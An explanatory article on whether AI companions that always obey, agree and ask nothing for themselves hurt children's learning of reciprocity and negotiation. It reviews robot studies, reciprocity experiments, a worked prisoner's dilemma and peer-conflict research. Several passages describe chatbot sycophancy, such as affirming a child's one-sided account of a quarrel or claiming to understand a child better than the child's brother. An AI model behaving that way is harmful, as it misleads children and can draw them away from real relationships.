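# Always-compliant AI companions and how children learn reciprocity and negotiation

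## Why might a companion that always complies be bad for a child?

An always-compliant companion is an AI toy, chatbot, robot or voice assistant that does not refuse, object or ask for anything for itself. Children have always had obedient toys, such as dolls, but the newer machines converse well enough that a child can treat one as a playmate. Since the early 2000s, psychologists who study how people interact with robots have worried that growing up with such a playmate could leave children worse at dealing with other children, who have wishes of their own.

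AI toys are plush animals and figures with a microphone, a speaker and a link to a language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to produce fitting replies). They chat freely, remember earlier chats and tailor their answers to the child, and their makers tend to sell them as an alternative to screens. Companion chatbots do much the same on a phone or computer. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a guide for parents from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP), compares using these programs to talking with a helpful friend, and warns that they are not safe for children. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri are mostly tools for playing music, setting timers and answering questions, though young children chat with them too. Few families own a humanoid robot, but much of the older research used one, and the best-known statement of the worry also involves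 one.

### The robot that fetches water

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) asked readers of *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* to imagine that a robot looks after their eight-year-old son every day after school. The boy thinks of the robot as a friend, maybe one of his best. He also orders it to bring him a glass of water, play cards with him and then play the game he wants to play, and the robot does all of it.

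Kahn and colleagues had two doubts about this arrangement. It might establish a relationship of master and servant, which most parents would not want their son to get used to. It might also remove the "tug and tussle" of peer interaction, in which two children want different things and have to sort it out. The second doubt rests on the psychologist Jean Piaget's 1932 argument that children work out what is fair largely among themselves, because among equals nobody can settle a dispute by authority. If Piaget was right, a playmate who never disagrees gives a child no disputes from which to learn fairness.

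Reciprocity means returning benefits or harms to those who gave them, and expecting others to do the same. It is contingent when it depends on how the partner behaved, so that a partner who stops sharing gets less. Negotiation means settling a clash of wishes through offers, reasons, compromise or taking turns, without using force or simply giving in.

When two eight-year-olds play the card game, one of them may prefer football, so the other has to offer a deal, such as cards now and football afterwards. If he breaks the deal or cheats, his friend can stay away tomorrow. The robot doesn't prefer another game, and it will play again tomorrow however the boy behaves today. The boy and the robot take turns laying down cards, but he never needs the robot's consent.

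All of this was a thought experiment. In the study reported earlier in the same paper, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent about fifteen minutes with a robot controlled by a hidden operator. The robot protested when an adult cut short its turn in a game. Kahn and colleagues therefore had data on how children see a robot that objects, but not on how a year with an obedient one affects an eight-year-old, and they posed the master-and-servant point as a question.

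*Children's Social Relationship with Current and Near-Future Robots* (Kahn, Gary and Shen, 2013) attributes the problem to robots being social partners and objects at the same time. Children can order objects about and sell them, but it would be wrong to treat a friend that way. A child can tell a robot a secret and later shut it in a cupboard without having to notice that these attitudes conflict. When Shen interviewed children about a robot sold in shops for *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (2015), nearly all the 8- and 9-year-olds thought it was wrong to hit the robot, but almost none objected to someone owning it.

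### Four things that "compliant" can mean

The boy's robot complies in several ways, and a designer could change one without changing the others.

- Obedience: the companion does what it is told. A child asks a smart speaker for the same song for the ninth time, and the song plays.
- Agreement: the companion affirms what the child says. A girl types that her friend was mean not to save her a seat, and the chatbot replies that she deserves better friends. Researchers use the word sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the facts warrant.
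- No claims of its own: the companion asks for nothing for itself. A talking bear never wants a go on the swing, and it never gets bored with the story.
- Ownership: the family can buy the companion, switch it off or throw it away. Dinner is ready, so the toy goes into a drawer in the middle of its sentence.

A family dog may obey on a good day, but it also needs breakfast and a walk in the rain. University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids' best friend* (2002), an early statement of the worry from the programme that Kahn ran with Batya Friedman, contrasts a real dog with a robot dog, which needs no food or walks and can be left in a closet during a skiing weekend. It argued that long familiarity with such a pet might weaken people's moral relationships with animals, and perhaps with other people. The concern is that the robot dog makes no claim on the child,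 which has little to do with whether it obeys.

Always agreeing with a child and never needing anything from her are separate problems with separate remedies, though people often confuse them. Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilding practitioner writing for the Kroc Institute in 2026, complained of both when she wrote that AI systems offer "care without counter-needs" and "affirmation without resistance". A developer could stop a chatbot from flattering the girl, and it would then tell her that her friend may not have seen her come in. That would be useful, but the chatbot would still need nothing from her, and she could take its help with her homework every evening for a year without ever owing it a favour.

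A talking toy might respond well to a child and still lack something important for development. Developmental researchers put great weight on "serve and return", the back-and-forth in which a child does something and a caregiver responds. A toy could be good at this, and more patient than a tired parent. But Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* raises the possibility that responsiveness alone is not what makes human relationships valuable for development. It cites *Human Raised*, in which Dana Suskind argues that children also benefit from friction, because they meet disagreement and misunderstanding and have to deal with somebody else's needs.

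Kahn and colleagues considered whether robots should sometimes "push back" by refusing, objecting or making a claim of their own, but found that option troubling too. Kahn did not expect companies to choose the design that was better for children, and told the University of Washington that they would pick whichever made the most money.

### Displacement, carryover and bad advice

The claim that an always-compliant companion is bad for a child is too vague to test. It combines at least three causal claims, each of which could be true without the others. Kahn and colleagues addressed two of them when they wrote that a designer of obedient robots must assume that mistreating robots does not lead to mistreating people and that robots will not crowd out human company. They called this "a lot to hope for", which is a fair point about the burden of proof but doesn't show that either harm occurs.

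Displacement is the simplest of the three, with time with the machine replacing time with other children. Grindal (2026), in *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, writes that four-year-olds who practise being friends learn to say what they want, propose compromises and adjust when things go wrong, and that companions that "never say no, never misunderstand and never leave" give them no chance to practise this. In Children and Screens' *AI social companions and youth*, the researcher Michael Robb similarly says that adolescents learn to handle disagreement and rejection through practice. Children may also lose support from friends. A researcher writing in Scientific American surveyed more than 1,000 teenagers in 2020 and found that, for those who said they were targets of bullying, keeping close to a friend helped more than any other strategy.

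Displacement does harm only if time with the companion replaces play with other children (and not, say, television), if that play involved some bargaining, and if the child gets so little practice elsewhere that the loss matters. The last condition is far from obvious for a boy with two brothers and a full school day. Once a child is using the companion, its compliance makes little difference to displacement, because a robot that often refused requests would take up just as much time. Compliance matters earlier, as a reason to choose the companion in the first place; Slachmuijlder reports that young users find AI "easier than talking to real people". A researcher could test displacement with time diaries, without examining the companion's replies.

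Carryover means that children bring behaviour or expectations learned with the machine into their dealings with people, as in the master-and-servant story. *Child-robot relationship formation*, a 2019 review of research on children and robots by Van Straten and colleagues, lists among the standard concerns that immoral treatment of robots might spill over to peers. Shen predicted the first step, that children will treat robots as social actors, in Live Science's *Robots Could Be Future Playmates for Kids*. A 15-year-old whom Shen later interviewed raised the second, asking what would stop a person who had trained themselves to damage robots from doing the same to their own child.

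Carryover does harm only if the child forms a habit with the machine, brings it to other people, and keeps it despite their reactions. The last condition gets too little attention. A boy who orders a classmate to fetch water will hear "get it yourself", probably within seconds, and if he keeps giving orders he will play alone. Because other children are good at correcting this behavior, carryover is most plausible for a child who has few playmates or whose playmates give in, and in those cases it overlaps with displacement.

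Kahn and colleagues supported the idea of carryover by analogy with violent television and video games. Psychologists still argue about how large those effects are, and shooting at figures on a screen is quite different from ordering a robot around. Grindal uses a different precedent. In the early 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised an infant chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald, and by Grindal's account they stopped after nine months because Donald had begun to behave like a chimpanzee. Grindal concludes that children learn to be like their companions, but this evidence comes from one boy and a live animal. It also suggests that a boy with an obedient robot would copy it and become more obliging, whereas Kahn and colleagues feared that he would get used to acting as a master. Researchers testing for carryover therefore have to specify which of these opposite predictions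 they are testing.

Bad advice from a companion that always agrees can harm a child before any habit forms. When a child describes a real quarrel to a chatbot, its agreement can make the quarrel worse. In Axios' *AI companions* (2025), Pilyoung Kim, who directs the Center for Brain, AI and Child, gave the example of a system telling a child that it understands them better than their brother does and is always there for them. A child who has just fallen out with that brother could take this as a reason not to go and find him.

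This, too, would cause harm only if children bring their quarrels to the machine, it sides with them more often than a parent or friend would after hearing the same one-sided account, and they act on what they hear. A single conversation could be enough, which makes this the easiest of the three stories to test by experiment. Researchers could give people different replies about a quarrel they are actually having, then see who apologises. The risk mostly concerns older children and teenagers, since preschoolers seldom type out a grievance. Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026) summarises a commentary in *The Lancet Child and Adolescent Health* by researchers at Arizona State University. They drew on survey data and an advisory board of high school students to argue that asking chatbots about friendships, family conflict and romance could change how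 teenagers learn to handle relationships. Such a commentary can show that the practice is worth studying, but not that the advice does damage.

### What can be said for the companion

Children may know the difference between an AI companion and a real friend. Grindal, a critic of these products, reports that 80% of American teenagers say they put real friends ahead of AI companions, and that two-thirds find talking to bots less satisfying than talking to friends. Teenagers who make this distinction have little reason to expect their friends to behave like bots. Grindal doubts that preschoolers can make it, because they are still learning to tell real from pretend. That doubt is sensible, but Grindal infers it from general facts about young children, not from measurements of how companions affect them.

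The psychologist Herbert Clark made a stronger version of this argument in 2008. He argued that people who treat a robot as a social being are playing along, much as an audience gets caught up in a play without mistaking the actor for the king. Kahn and colleagues replied that the children in their study kept to their views through a long interview, even when the interviewer challenged them, and that the children's behaviour matched what they said. They also cited a 2010 dissertation by Rachel Severson, who asked 7- and 10-year-olds whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Children who had credited the dinosaur with social and moral qualities said no, whereas children asked the same question about a stuffed dog did refer to pretending.

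That reply addresses pretending but not the main point. A child can sincerely believe that a robot has feelings and still know that it isn't a classmate. Children who call a robot a friend and see nothing wrong with selling it are doing what Kahn, Gary and Shen feared, but their attitude to ownership also suggests that they don't put the robot in the same category as people. If they keep the two categories separate, it isn't obvious how behavior learned with a robot would carry over to people.

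*The Virtuous Servant Owner*, an essay on the ethics of social robots, offers a moral defence of giving orders. It draws on the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who described how a decent master should treat a servant. It proposes that people can command a humanoid robot without harming their character if they speak calmly, say please and thank you, and never shout at it or hit it. This answers the fear that children will learn cruelty or rudeness, but it does much less to help them learn negotiation, because a child who gives orders politely still gets their way every time.

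The case for a patient companion is strongest for a child who has nobody to play with, because, at least at first, it displaces no other company. *Are friends electric?*, a review of the benefits and risks of human-robot relationships, accepts that robot dolls and pets can encourage caring behaviour and provide social contact that a child might otherwise lack, but urges caution about robots that take over the role of a parent. Grindal notes that some teenagers use AI companions to rehearse awkward conversations before having them for real. A shy 13-year-old who practises asking to join a game, and then asks, has gained something. But because the companion is equally pleasant whether or not the child ever asks, practising every evening can also become a comfortable way to put it off.

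*Child-centered home service design for a family robot companion* cites studies in which children's social anxiety fell after activities with robots, and others in which role-play with a robot helped children to recognise and express emotions. But those robots led the children through games, exercise and role-play that adults had planned. The studies are therefore weak evidence of what an eight-year-old would learn from a machine that brings him water when he asks.

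## How do children learn to reciprocate and take turns?

Babies take turns making sounds within months of birth. Most children are nearly five before they will let a playmate have a sticker because they expect to get the next one. Psychologists call both of these turn-taking, which can mislead, because only the second requires a child to give something up. An always-compliant companion could be a good partner for exchanging sounds and still give a child no experience of waiting for something they want while someone else has a turn.

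### Taking turns at talking

Adults in conversation typically leave about a fifth of a second between turns. In *Human turn-taking development* (2025), Cosper and Pika review evidence that infants notice this kind of timing long before they can talk. In one experiment, 4-month-olds treated their mother's behavior as a response to them if it came within about three seconds, or two seconds for speech and touch. In another, brain activity in 6- and 9-month-olds differed between a caregiver's prompt replies (under 1.5 seconds) and late ones (over 2 seconds).

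Babies seem to learn some of the timing of turn-taking from the people around them, since it develops differently in German families and among the Nso of Cameroon. But few researchers have followed the same children for years, and Cosper and Pika found no later work supporting an older claim that children take turns like adults by age six.

These are studies of babies with their caregivers, so any benefit from a talking toy's prompt replies is an inference.

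### Sharing before keeping score

Children help and share before they reciprocate, which counts against the idea that they start out selfish and become generous because generosity gets repaid. Toddlers help without being asked, and they will climb over obstacles or leave a fun activity to do it. Warneken (2015) notes that they help other children as well as adults, that they do so when their parents are absent, and that children under five don't seem to care whether anyone is watching. In *Young Children Share the Spoils After Collaboration* (2011), Warneken, Lohse and colleagues found that 3-year-olds who had worked with another child to get rewards mostly split them equally. Children can help and share in these ways without remembering a past favour or expecting one in return.

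Children begin to repay sharing at about age three. In *The emergence of contingent reciprocity in young children*, Warneken and Tomasello (2013) let 2- and 3-year-olds run out of the pieces they needed for a game. A puppet then either shared its own pieces or did not, and later the child had a chance to share with the puppet. The 3-year-olds gave more to a puppet that had shared with them, while the 2-year-olds gave similar amounts either way. When the experimenters tested helping instead of sharing, the puppet's earlier behaviour made no difference at either age. Warneken and Tomasello concluded that children are spontaneously generous at first and later come to regulate their generosity through reciprocity.

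Children as young as three reciprocate based on how they were treated as well as how much they received. In *Giving Is Nicer than Taking* (Vogelsang and Tomasello, 2016), a puppet reached the same division either by giving from its own pile or by taking from the child's. Both 3- and 5-year-olds were less generous in return after the puppet had taken. Vaish, Hepach and Tomasello (2018) found that young children also gave more back to someone who had benefited them on purpose than to someone who had done so by accident.

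The same pattern appeared at a later age when both partners were real children. House, Henrich and colleagues (2013), in *The development of contingent reciprocity in children*, tested 80 American children aged 3 to 7½, mostly paired with a classmate. The two sat face to face and took turns choosing between a card that gave each of them a token worth a sticker and a card that gave a token only to the chooser, so the chooser gave up nothing by being generous. Children aged 5 and over chose the generous card 70% of the time when their partner had just done so, and 40% of the time when the partner had not. A partner's last choice had little effect on 3- and 4-year-olds. House and colleagues estimated that children reliably match both kindness and selfishness by about five and a half.

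It isn't clear why 3-year-olds would keep track of what a puppet shared but not what a classmate did. It may be because the puppet shared when the child badly needed something, whereas with classmates the child had to follow a run of small choices over several rounds. Children may also find everyday exchanges easier to follow than a laboratory game. Observers have found that preschoolers give most to the classmates who give most to them, but this could be because friends do more of everything together. *Short-term direct reciprocity of prosocial behaviors in Japanese preschool children* raises this problem with one early observational study, which didn't control for how often the children were friendly to each other in general.

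Friendship seems to have made children in House's experiment more generous without making their generosity depend more on what their partner chose. Teachers rated how close most of the pairs were, and children chose the generous card more often with closer friends. They did not match those friends' choices any more strictly.

### Giving up a turn to get one back

Children learn to return favours about two years before they learn to do favours in the hope of getting one later. Returning a favour only requires a child to remember what someone did for her, but doing one in the hope of a return requires her to predict how her behaviour will change the other person's.

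Sebastián-Enesco and Warneken (2015), in *The shadow of the future*, compared how 3- and 5-year-olds shared with a puppet in two situations. In one, the child and the puppet alternated as giver and receiver, so the puppet could reciprocate, while in the other it could not. The 5-year-olds shared more when the puppet could reciprocate, but the 3-year-olds did not.

In *Pay to play*, children could share a more or less attractive item with a person who then chose whether to play a game with them or with somebody else. Over repeated trials, 5- and 7-year-olds learned to share the better item, but 3-year-olds did not. This resembles a playground, where a child has to persuade others to play with her. The robot in Kahn's thought experiment would have played with the boy whatever he did.

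Children may start sharing in expectation of a return at a slightly younger age if a partner promises aloud to reciprocate. *Five-Year-Old Preschoolers' Sharing is Influenced by Anticipated Reciprocation* describes an earlier experiment in which 4-year-olds preferred to share with a partner who had the means to repay them. But both possible partners had said they would share with whoever shared with them, and the children had to pick one of the two.

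Researchers have also studied how children take turns when two of them want the same thing. In *One for You, One for Me*, Melis, Grocke and colleagues (2016) put pairs of children from the same day-care group on opposite sides of a table with two sliding trays. Each tray held a sticker that only one of the children could reach. To get a sticker, they had to pull the same tray together, which made the sticker on the other tray drop out of reach. On each of 24 trials, either one child got a sticker or neither did, so the children could end up with equal numbers only by alternating.

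The 24 pairs of 5-year-olds got a sticker on 99.5% of trials. Fourteen of those pairs settled into taking turns, eight of them from the start, and in five other pairs one child took at least three-quarters of the stickers. The 24 pairs aged three and a half succeeded on 62% of trials. Only two of these pairs started taking turns. In seven, one child took most of the stickers, and eight never found a solution.

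Pairs in both age groups made about 12 demands for their own side during the session. The younger children demanded the sticker regardless of who had got the last one. The 5-year-olds demanded less after a trial they had won, and their demands succeeded more often after a trial they had lost. They were in effect claiming a turn, and their partners recognised the claim.

Melis and colleagues gave a similar task to 12 chimpanzees, who never settled into taking turns and cooperated less as the sessions went on. In more than half of the failed trials, one or both animals had left the apparatus. Taking turns is worthwhile in large part because a partner who gets nothing can walk away.

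In *Children Coordinate in a Recurrent Social Dilemma by Taking Turns*, Grueneisen and Tomasello had pairs of 5-year-olds steer toy trains, each carrying a reward, straight towards each other. If neither child swerved, the trains crashed and both children got nothing. The children coordinated partly by taking turns and partly by having the less dominant child give way, so not every pair reached an equal arrangement.

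Growing up probably accounts for some of the change between three and five, whoever the child plays with. Melis and colleagues point to patience, a sense of fairness and the ability to think about a sequence of events. Sebastián-Enesco and Warneken found that children who were better at waiting for a reward shared more in both conditions, including the one where the puppet couldn't repay them.

### A repeated sharing game

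A small calculation shows why it matters that a partner can stop cooperating. Suppose Mia plays a game for coins with a partner. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to share or keep. If both share, they get 3 coins each, and if both keep, they get 1 each. If one keeps while the other shares, the keeper gets 5 and the sharer gets nothing.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, Mia gets more coins by keeping, whether her partner keeps too (1 instead of 0) or doesn't (5 instead of 3). But if both players reason this way, they each end up with 1 coin when they could each have had 3.

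If the game repeats, with a chance *d* of another round after each one, it lasts 1/(1−*d*) rounds on average. Against a partner who always shares, Mia can expect 3/(1−*d*) coins in total if she shares every time and 5/(1−*d*) if she keeps every time, so keeping earns more however long the game is likely to last.

Suppose instead that her partner shares until Mia first refuses and then never shares again, a strategy known as Grim. Sharing still brings her 3/(1−*d*). If she keeps, she gets 5 coins once and then 1 coin in every later round, which comes to 5 + *d*/(1−*d*). Sharing is at least as good when

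3/(1−*d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1−*d*).

Multiplying both sides by (1−*d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* has to be at least one half. The table gives Mia's expected total for three values of *d*.

| Chance of another round | Partner always shares: Mia shares | Partner always shares: Mia keeps | Grim partner: Mia shares | Grim partner: Mia keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
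| 0.8 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 9 |

A longer relationship gives Mia a reason to share with the Grim partner, but with the partner who always shares, it only increases what she gains by taking advantage.

These sums count only Mia's own coins. If she also cares about what her partner gets, and values each of the partner's coins at a fraction *w* of one of her own, then a round of sharing with the ever-generous partner is worth 3 + 3*w* to her, while keeping is worth 5. She will share if *w* is at least two-thirds, even though this partner would never retaliate if she kept. A child who is fond of a friend may well value the friend's coins that much. But a companion that asks for nothing has no use for coins, so Mia has no such reason to share with it. In that respect it is less like a human friend than the partner who always shares, because that partner gets nothing when Mia keeps.

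Children do respond to the prospect of future rounds. In *The shadow of the future promotes cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Blake, Rand and colleagues (2015) had 64 American children, averaging 11.6 years old, play a version on laptops for points they could trade for prizes. The payoffs matched Mia's, except that a lone keeper got 4 coins. Some classes played six rounds at a time with the same anonymous partner, and others got a new partner every round. The odds of sharing were about 1.8 times as high with a lasting partner, and the difference was present from the first round. Blake and colleagues assigned whole classrooms, only five in total, to each version, so differences between the classes may explain part of the gap.

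The children also adjusted to what their partner had just done. After sharing, a child shared again 53% of the time if the partner had also shared, but only 11% if the partner had kept. Boys tended to behave like the Grim partner, whereas girls more often went back to sharing after they had refused. But only 12 boys played the repeated game, and Blake and colleagues warn that sex differences of this kind often fail to replicate.

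The children were not simply maximising coins. They knew that each game lasted six rounds. A player who cared only about coins would keep in the sixth round, when nobody can retaliate, then in the fifth, since both players will keep in the sixth anyway, and so on back to the first. But the children's sharing did not drop significantly in the last round. And when a child had kept while her partner shared, she shared in the next round 39% of the time. That could have been remorse or a sensible guess that her partner would soon stop sharing.

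A newer experiment separates these motives better. In *Children Cheat to Return a Favor* (2025), Tietz, Warneken and Grueneisen studied 184 German children aged 5 to 8. An adult playing alongside the child won some stickers, and either shared one that the child particularly wanted or kept them all. The child then had a chance to win the adult a sticker by peeking during a guessing game while alone in the room. Children cheated more for an adult who had shared. They did so most in the final round, which the experimenter had announced as the last, when there was little left to gain from the adult's goodwill. Tietz and colleagues think the children felt they had a debt to settle. The children presumably didn't think cheating was fine, because nearly everyone in a separate group of 48 advised a story character against peeking, even to repay a favour.

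House and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Fishbein and Kaminski in which children aged 6 to 11 played a game with a partner whom the researchers had secretly trained to help every time. The children could have exploited this, but they helped back about 68% of the time. The game was short and the partner was human, so we can't infer from it how a year of one-sided generosity would affect children. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect children to turn selfish as soon as selfishness goes unpunished.

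The children in that experiment reciprocated less when the experimenter had told the partner to help. If they discount help that somebody else ordered, they may also feel they owe little to a machine that helps because a company designed it to. That would depend on what they think a machine is, which Fishbein and Kaminski did not test.

### What adults can teach

Adults can teach much of this directly. A parent can tell a child it is her brother's turn, set a timer for the swing, or insist that a child who accepted half a biscuit yesterday offers half of hers today. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026) cites evidence that children are sensitive to social norms by age three and have internalised them by middle childhood.

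Differences between cultures suggest that such teaching has an effect. Zeidler and colleagues gave pairs of children aged 5 to 10 a resource that only one child could use at a time. Nearly all the German pairs alternated straight away. Among Samburu herders and Kikuyu farmers in Kenya, one child usually took everything on the first trial, and in about half of the pairs the other child took it on the second. *Chimpanzees monopolize and children take turns in a limited resource problem* interprets those swaps as a sign that alternating isn't exclusive to Western children. That seems right, although two trials give a pair only one chance to swap, and the German children clearly took turns more readily.

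The rules for dividing things also vary by culture. Schäfer (2015) found that children from a Western society split the proceeds of joint work in proportion to what each child had contributed. Children from an African herding society led by elders ignored contribution, and those from an egalitarian, partly hunter-gatherer society divided things more equally than either group. In an article on the turn-taking research, the Jacobs Foundation concludes that children everywhere seem to become fairer as they grow, but that their culture shapes what they count as fair.

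Some of the evidence on toddlers is hard to interpret because adults influenced what the children did. In a 1985 study that House and colleagues discuss, parents told one child of two and a half or three to pass a toy over a barrier to another, who later had a toy to pass back. In nine of ten pairs, the second child shared only if the first had. That looks like contingent reciprocity, but the children may just have been doing what the adults told them.

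A parent can't easily give a child a rule for judging a particular partner, such as whether one girl returns what she borrows or how often one boy will put up with going second before he leaves. Children learn these things from experience. In *Trusting Wisely?* (2026), 96 children aged 6 to 11 played 40 rounds of a game in which they could entrust something to a partner who usually reciprocated or to one who usually did not. They came to share more with the trustworthy partner, and they changed their behaviour less as their impressions settled. Children's judgement also becomes somewhat finer with age. *The development of trust and altruism during childhood* found that 9- and 10-year-olds gave more attention than 4- and 5-year-olds to who the other player was and how likely a return would be.

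To learn this, a child needs partners who differ from one another and respond to how she treats them. A companion that behaves the same way however she treats it gives her very little to learn.

The partner doesn't have to be another child. Many of the experiments on preschoolers used a puppet, Tietz and colleagues used an adult, and the children in Blake's study saw only a pair of hands on a screen. A parent who sometimes says "no, you had the last two goes" is also a responsive partner. In *Young children display an increase in prosocial donating* (2017), Messer, Burgess and colleagues examined whether it matters that the partner is a child by comparing pairs of children aged about six with a condition without a child partner. They concluded that the children were responding to how their partner had treated them, and that they gave more when a selfish partner turned generous. This supports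 the view that a partner's conduct matters, but it doesn't show that children can learn reciprocity only from other children.

None of these experiments shows that practice with responsive partners makes children reciprocate. Most compare children of different ages, which shows when a skill appears but little about how children acquire it. Some children did seem to learn within a session. Melis's pairs took turns more as the trials went on, and the older children in *Pay to play* offered the better item only after several rounds. But House and colleagues saw so little change over a session that they thought the children had arrived with their strategies already formed. By then those children had spent years with parents, siblings and classmates who sometimes refused them, and nobody has measured how much of that experience a child needs.

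## What do quarrels with other children teach about negotiation?

Five-year-olds can settle a contest over stickers by taking turns, because the same choice recurs and the fair arrangement is easy to see. Most quarrels are less clear-cut. Two children both want to be the doctor, or they disagree about who had the scooter first, and unless one of them wins, they have to find a solution by talking.

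Psychologists count any disagreement between children as a conflict, however calm. In Laursen and Hafen's (2009) account, *Future Directions in the Study of Close Relationships*, anger and aggression may accompany a conflict but don't define it. In what they call a coercive conflict, the children get angry and use threats or force, and one of them loses out. In a constructive conflict, they stay fairly calm and negotiate a result that both can accept. Children also drift away from many conflicts without settling anything.

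### Why equals have to explain themselves

When two six-year-olds disagree about the rules of marbles, neither has the authority to settle it. In Piaget's view, each therefore has to give reasons the other might accept, and hears the other's reasons too. It is uncomfortable to find that an equal disagrees, and Piaget believed this discomfort pushes children to reconsider what they think.

On this account, quarrels teach children by prompting them to exchange reasons. An adult who argued with a child instead of deciding for her might then teach her almost as much as another child would. Laursen and Hafen cite some evidence for this from a 1993 study by Ann Kruger. Children's thinking advanced more after conflict with peers than after conflict with parents, but the difference came largely from how often the conversation required them to elaborate, justify and think critically.

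Children are also less equal than Piaget's argument suggests. One child may be bigger or more popular, or own the marbles. In Grueneisen and Tomasello's train game, the less dominant child often gave way, and a dominant child who can count on that has little need to give reasons.

The American psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan, in lectures published in 1953, placed the important change later and tied it to friendship. He thought that at around nine a child typically finds a "chum", a close friend whose happiness comes to matter almost as much as the child's own. In his terms, younger children cooperate by following rules that get each of them what they want, while chums collaborate by adjusting to each other's needs. Sullivan's argument therefore requires a friend the child would hate to lose, while an opponent of equal standing is enough for Piaget's.

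### One digger, two children

Robert Selman, a developmental psychologist, classified the ways children handle conflict by how well they take both points of view into account. Leadbeater, Ohan and Hoglund (2006), in *How Children’s Justifications of the “Best Thing to Do” in Peer Conflicts*, list the four levels as impulsive, unilateral, reciprocal and mutual. A child who moves up the levels gets better at coordinating her own view with the other child's and at thinking beyond the next few minutes.

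Suppose that Sam has the only digger in the sandpit and Leila wants it.

- Impulsive: Leila grabs the digger, or she bursts into tears and runs away.
- Unilateral: she orders Sam to hand it over and threatens to tell. If he orders her to go away, she obeys.
- Reciprocal: she offers a deal, such as five minutes each, or her bucket in exchange for the digger.
- Mutual: she asks what Sam is making. He needs the digger to finish a canal, so they plan a harbour at the end of it, which she can start with her hands, and both of them still want to play together tomorrow.

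Giving in belongs at the same low levels as force because only one child's wish counts in both cases. Making a deal is better, but it can still leave one child unhappy. CR Education's *Reciprocal strategies*, a glossary entry for teachers, explains that children at this level know both sides have to agree but don't yet understand that the agreement should satisfy both. For example, Leila might talk Sam into five minutes each when he needs ten to finish the canal, and be surprised when he is cross.

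Selman's scheme makes the worry about always-compliant companions more precise. A child who gives orders is using a unilateral strategy, which works only if the other side obeys. Leila's orders to Sam often fail, which gives her a reason to try a trade, but her orders to the companion always succeed. This is an inference from the scheme, and nobody has tested whether children who spend time with such machines stay longer at the unilateral level.

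Researchers usually measure the levels by asking children about imaginary disputes, so the answers may not reflect how the children behave. Selman held that good reasoning is necessary for consistently good conduct but doesn't guarantee it. Leadbeater and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Keith Yeates and colleagues of children in grades three to seven, in which teachers rated those who reasoned at higher levels as better at dealing with provocation.

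Leadbeater and colleagues followed 423 Canadian children from first to third grade. After hearing stories in which a goat or a puppy disrupted other animals' play, the children chose the best response and explained their choice. As they got older, they more often gave reasons that fitted the story and mentioned other animals' views or what would happen later. Teachers reported more emotional and behavioural problems in second and third grade among children whose reasons were about getting somebody into trouble or staying out of trouble themselves.

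*How Schoolchildren Propose to Negotiate*, a study of 96 children aged 8 and 11, likewise reports that sociable children showed more skill in imaginary conflicts than socially withdrawn ones. This could be because children learn to negotiate by playing with others, or because children who negotiate badly have a miserable time in the playground and start to avoid it.

### What children do when they disagree

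Laurie Stevahn and colleagues asked kindergarten children in 2000 what they would do in a dispute over a computer. Leadbeater and colleagues report that 38% said they would appeal to a norm such as fairness, 29% would tell the teacher, 25% would withdraw and only 6% would command or threaten the other child. The last figure is probably too low, because children may describe themselves as more reasonable than they are.

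Preschoolers object when they get less. In *Non-Egalitarian Allocations among Preschool Peers in a Face-to-Face Bargaining Task*, pairs of children had to agree whether to pull a tray that rewarded them equally or one that gave one child more. Pairs aged three and a half protested on 42% of trials and pairs aged five on 36%, mostly against getting the small share. Some children also protested against the equal tray, often because their partner had received the large share on an earlier trial, so equal rewards would leave the protesting child with less overall. But even face to face, four of the 12 younger pairs never protested.

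Children seem to acquire better strategies before they give up worse ones. *The influence of children's emotional comprehension on peer conflict resolution strategies* compared children aged 3, 4 and 5. Average scores for positive strategies rose with age, from 11.7 to 15.3 to 18.6. Average scores for negative strategies were 15.4 at age 3 and 16.4 at age 4, then fell to 13.8 at age 5. Each age group consisted of different children, so the scores can't show how any one child changed.

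The trend continues into adolescence. A 2001 meta-analysis by Brett Laursen, Barry Finkelstein and Nancy Townsend Betts examined how peers end their disputes. According to *The dimensionality of the Conflict Resolution Styles Inventory across age and relationships*, it found that coercion between peers becomes less common with age, while negotiation and disengagement become more common by late adolescence. Disputes with parents follow the same pattern. The usual explanation is that compromise depends on empathy and on seeing another person's point of view, both of which take years to develop.

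In that result, teenagers get better at letting things go as well as at striking deals. Walking away from a silly argument is often wise, but it becomes a problem when the matter is important and nobody returns to it. A chatbot makes it very easy to leave a disagreement unresolved, because a teenager who closes the app partway through doesn't have to face it in class the next day.

### Friends can leave and siblings can't

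Fonzi, Schneider and colleagues (1997), in *Predicting Children's Friendship Status from Their Dyadic Interaction in Structured Situations*, gave pairs of Italian 8-year-olds one chocolate egg with a toy inside. The children had three minutes to decide how to divide it and couldn't open it until they had reported a decision. Friends negotiated for longer and made more proposals than children who were not friends. They also more often accepted an offer in part or with a condition (34% of pairs of friends, compared with 12% of the other pairs).

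Fonzi and colleagues then checked which friendships lasted until the end of the school year. They had noted whether either child made a counter-offer that took account of what the partner had said or wanted. Of the 65 pairs who stayed friends, 31 (48%) had made at least one such offer, but only 7 of the 27 pairs who did not stay friends (26%) had done so.

The negotiation was observed first, which is better evidence than measuring both at the same time, but it doesn't show that listening kept the friendships going. Children who liked each other more to begin with might listen better and also be more likely to stay friends. Unexpectedly, considerate counter-offers at the start of the year were slightly more common between non-friends (50% of pairs) than between friends (41%). Fonzi and colleagues suggest that this happened by chance because there were only 26 pairs of non-friends, or that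 children become considerate negotiators through being friends.

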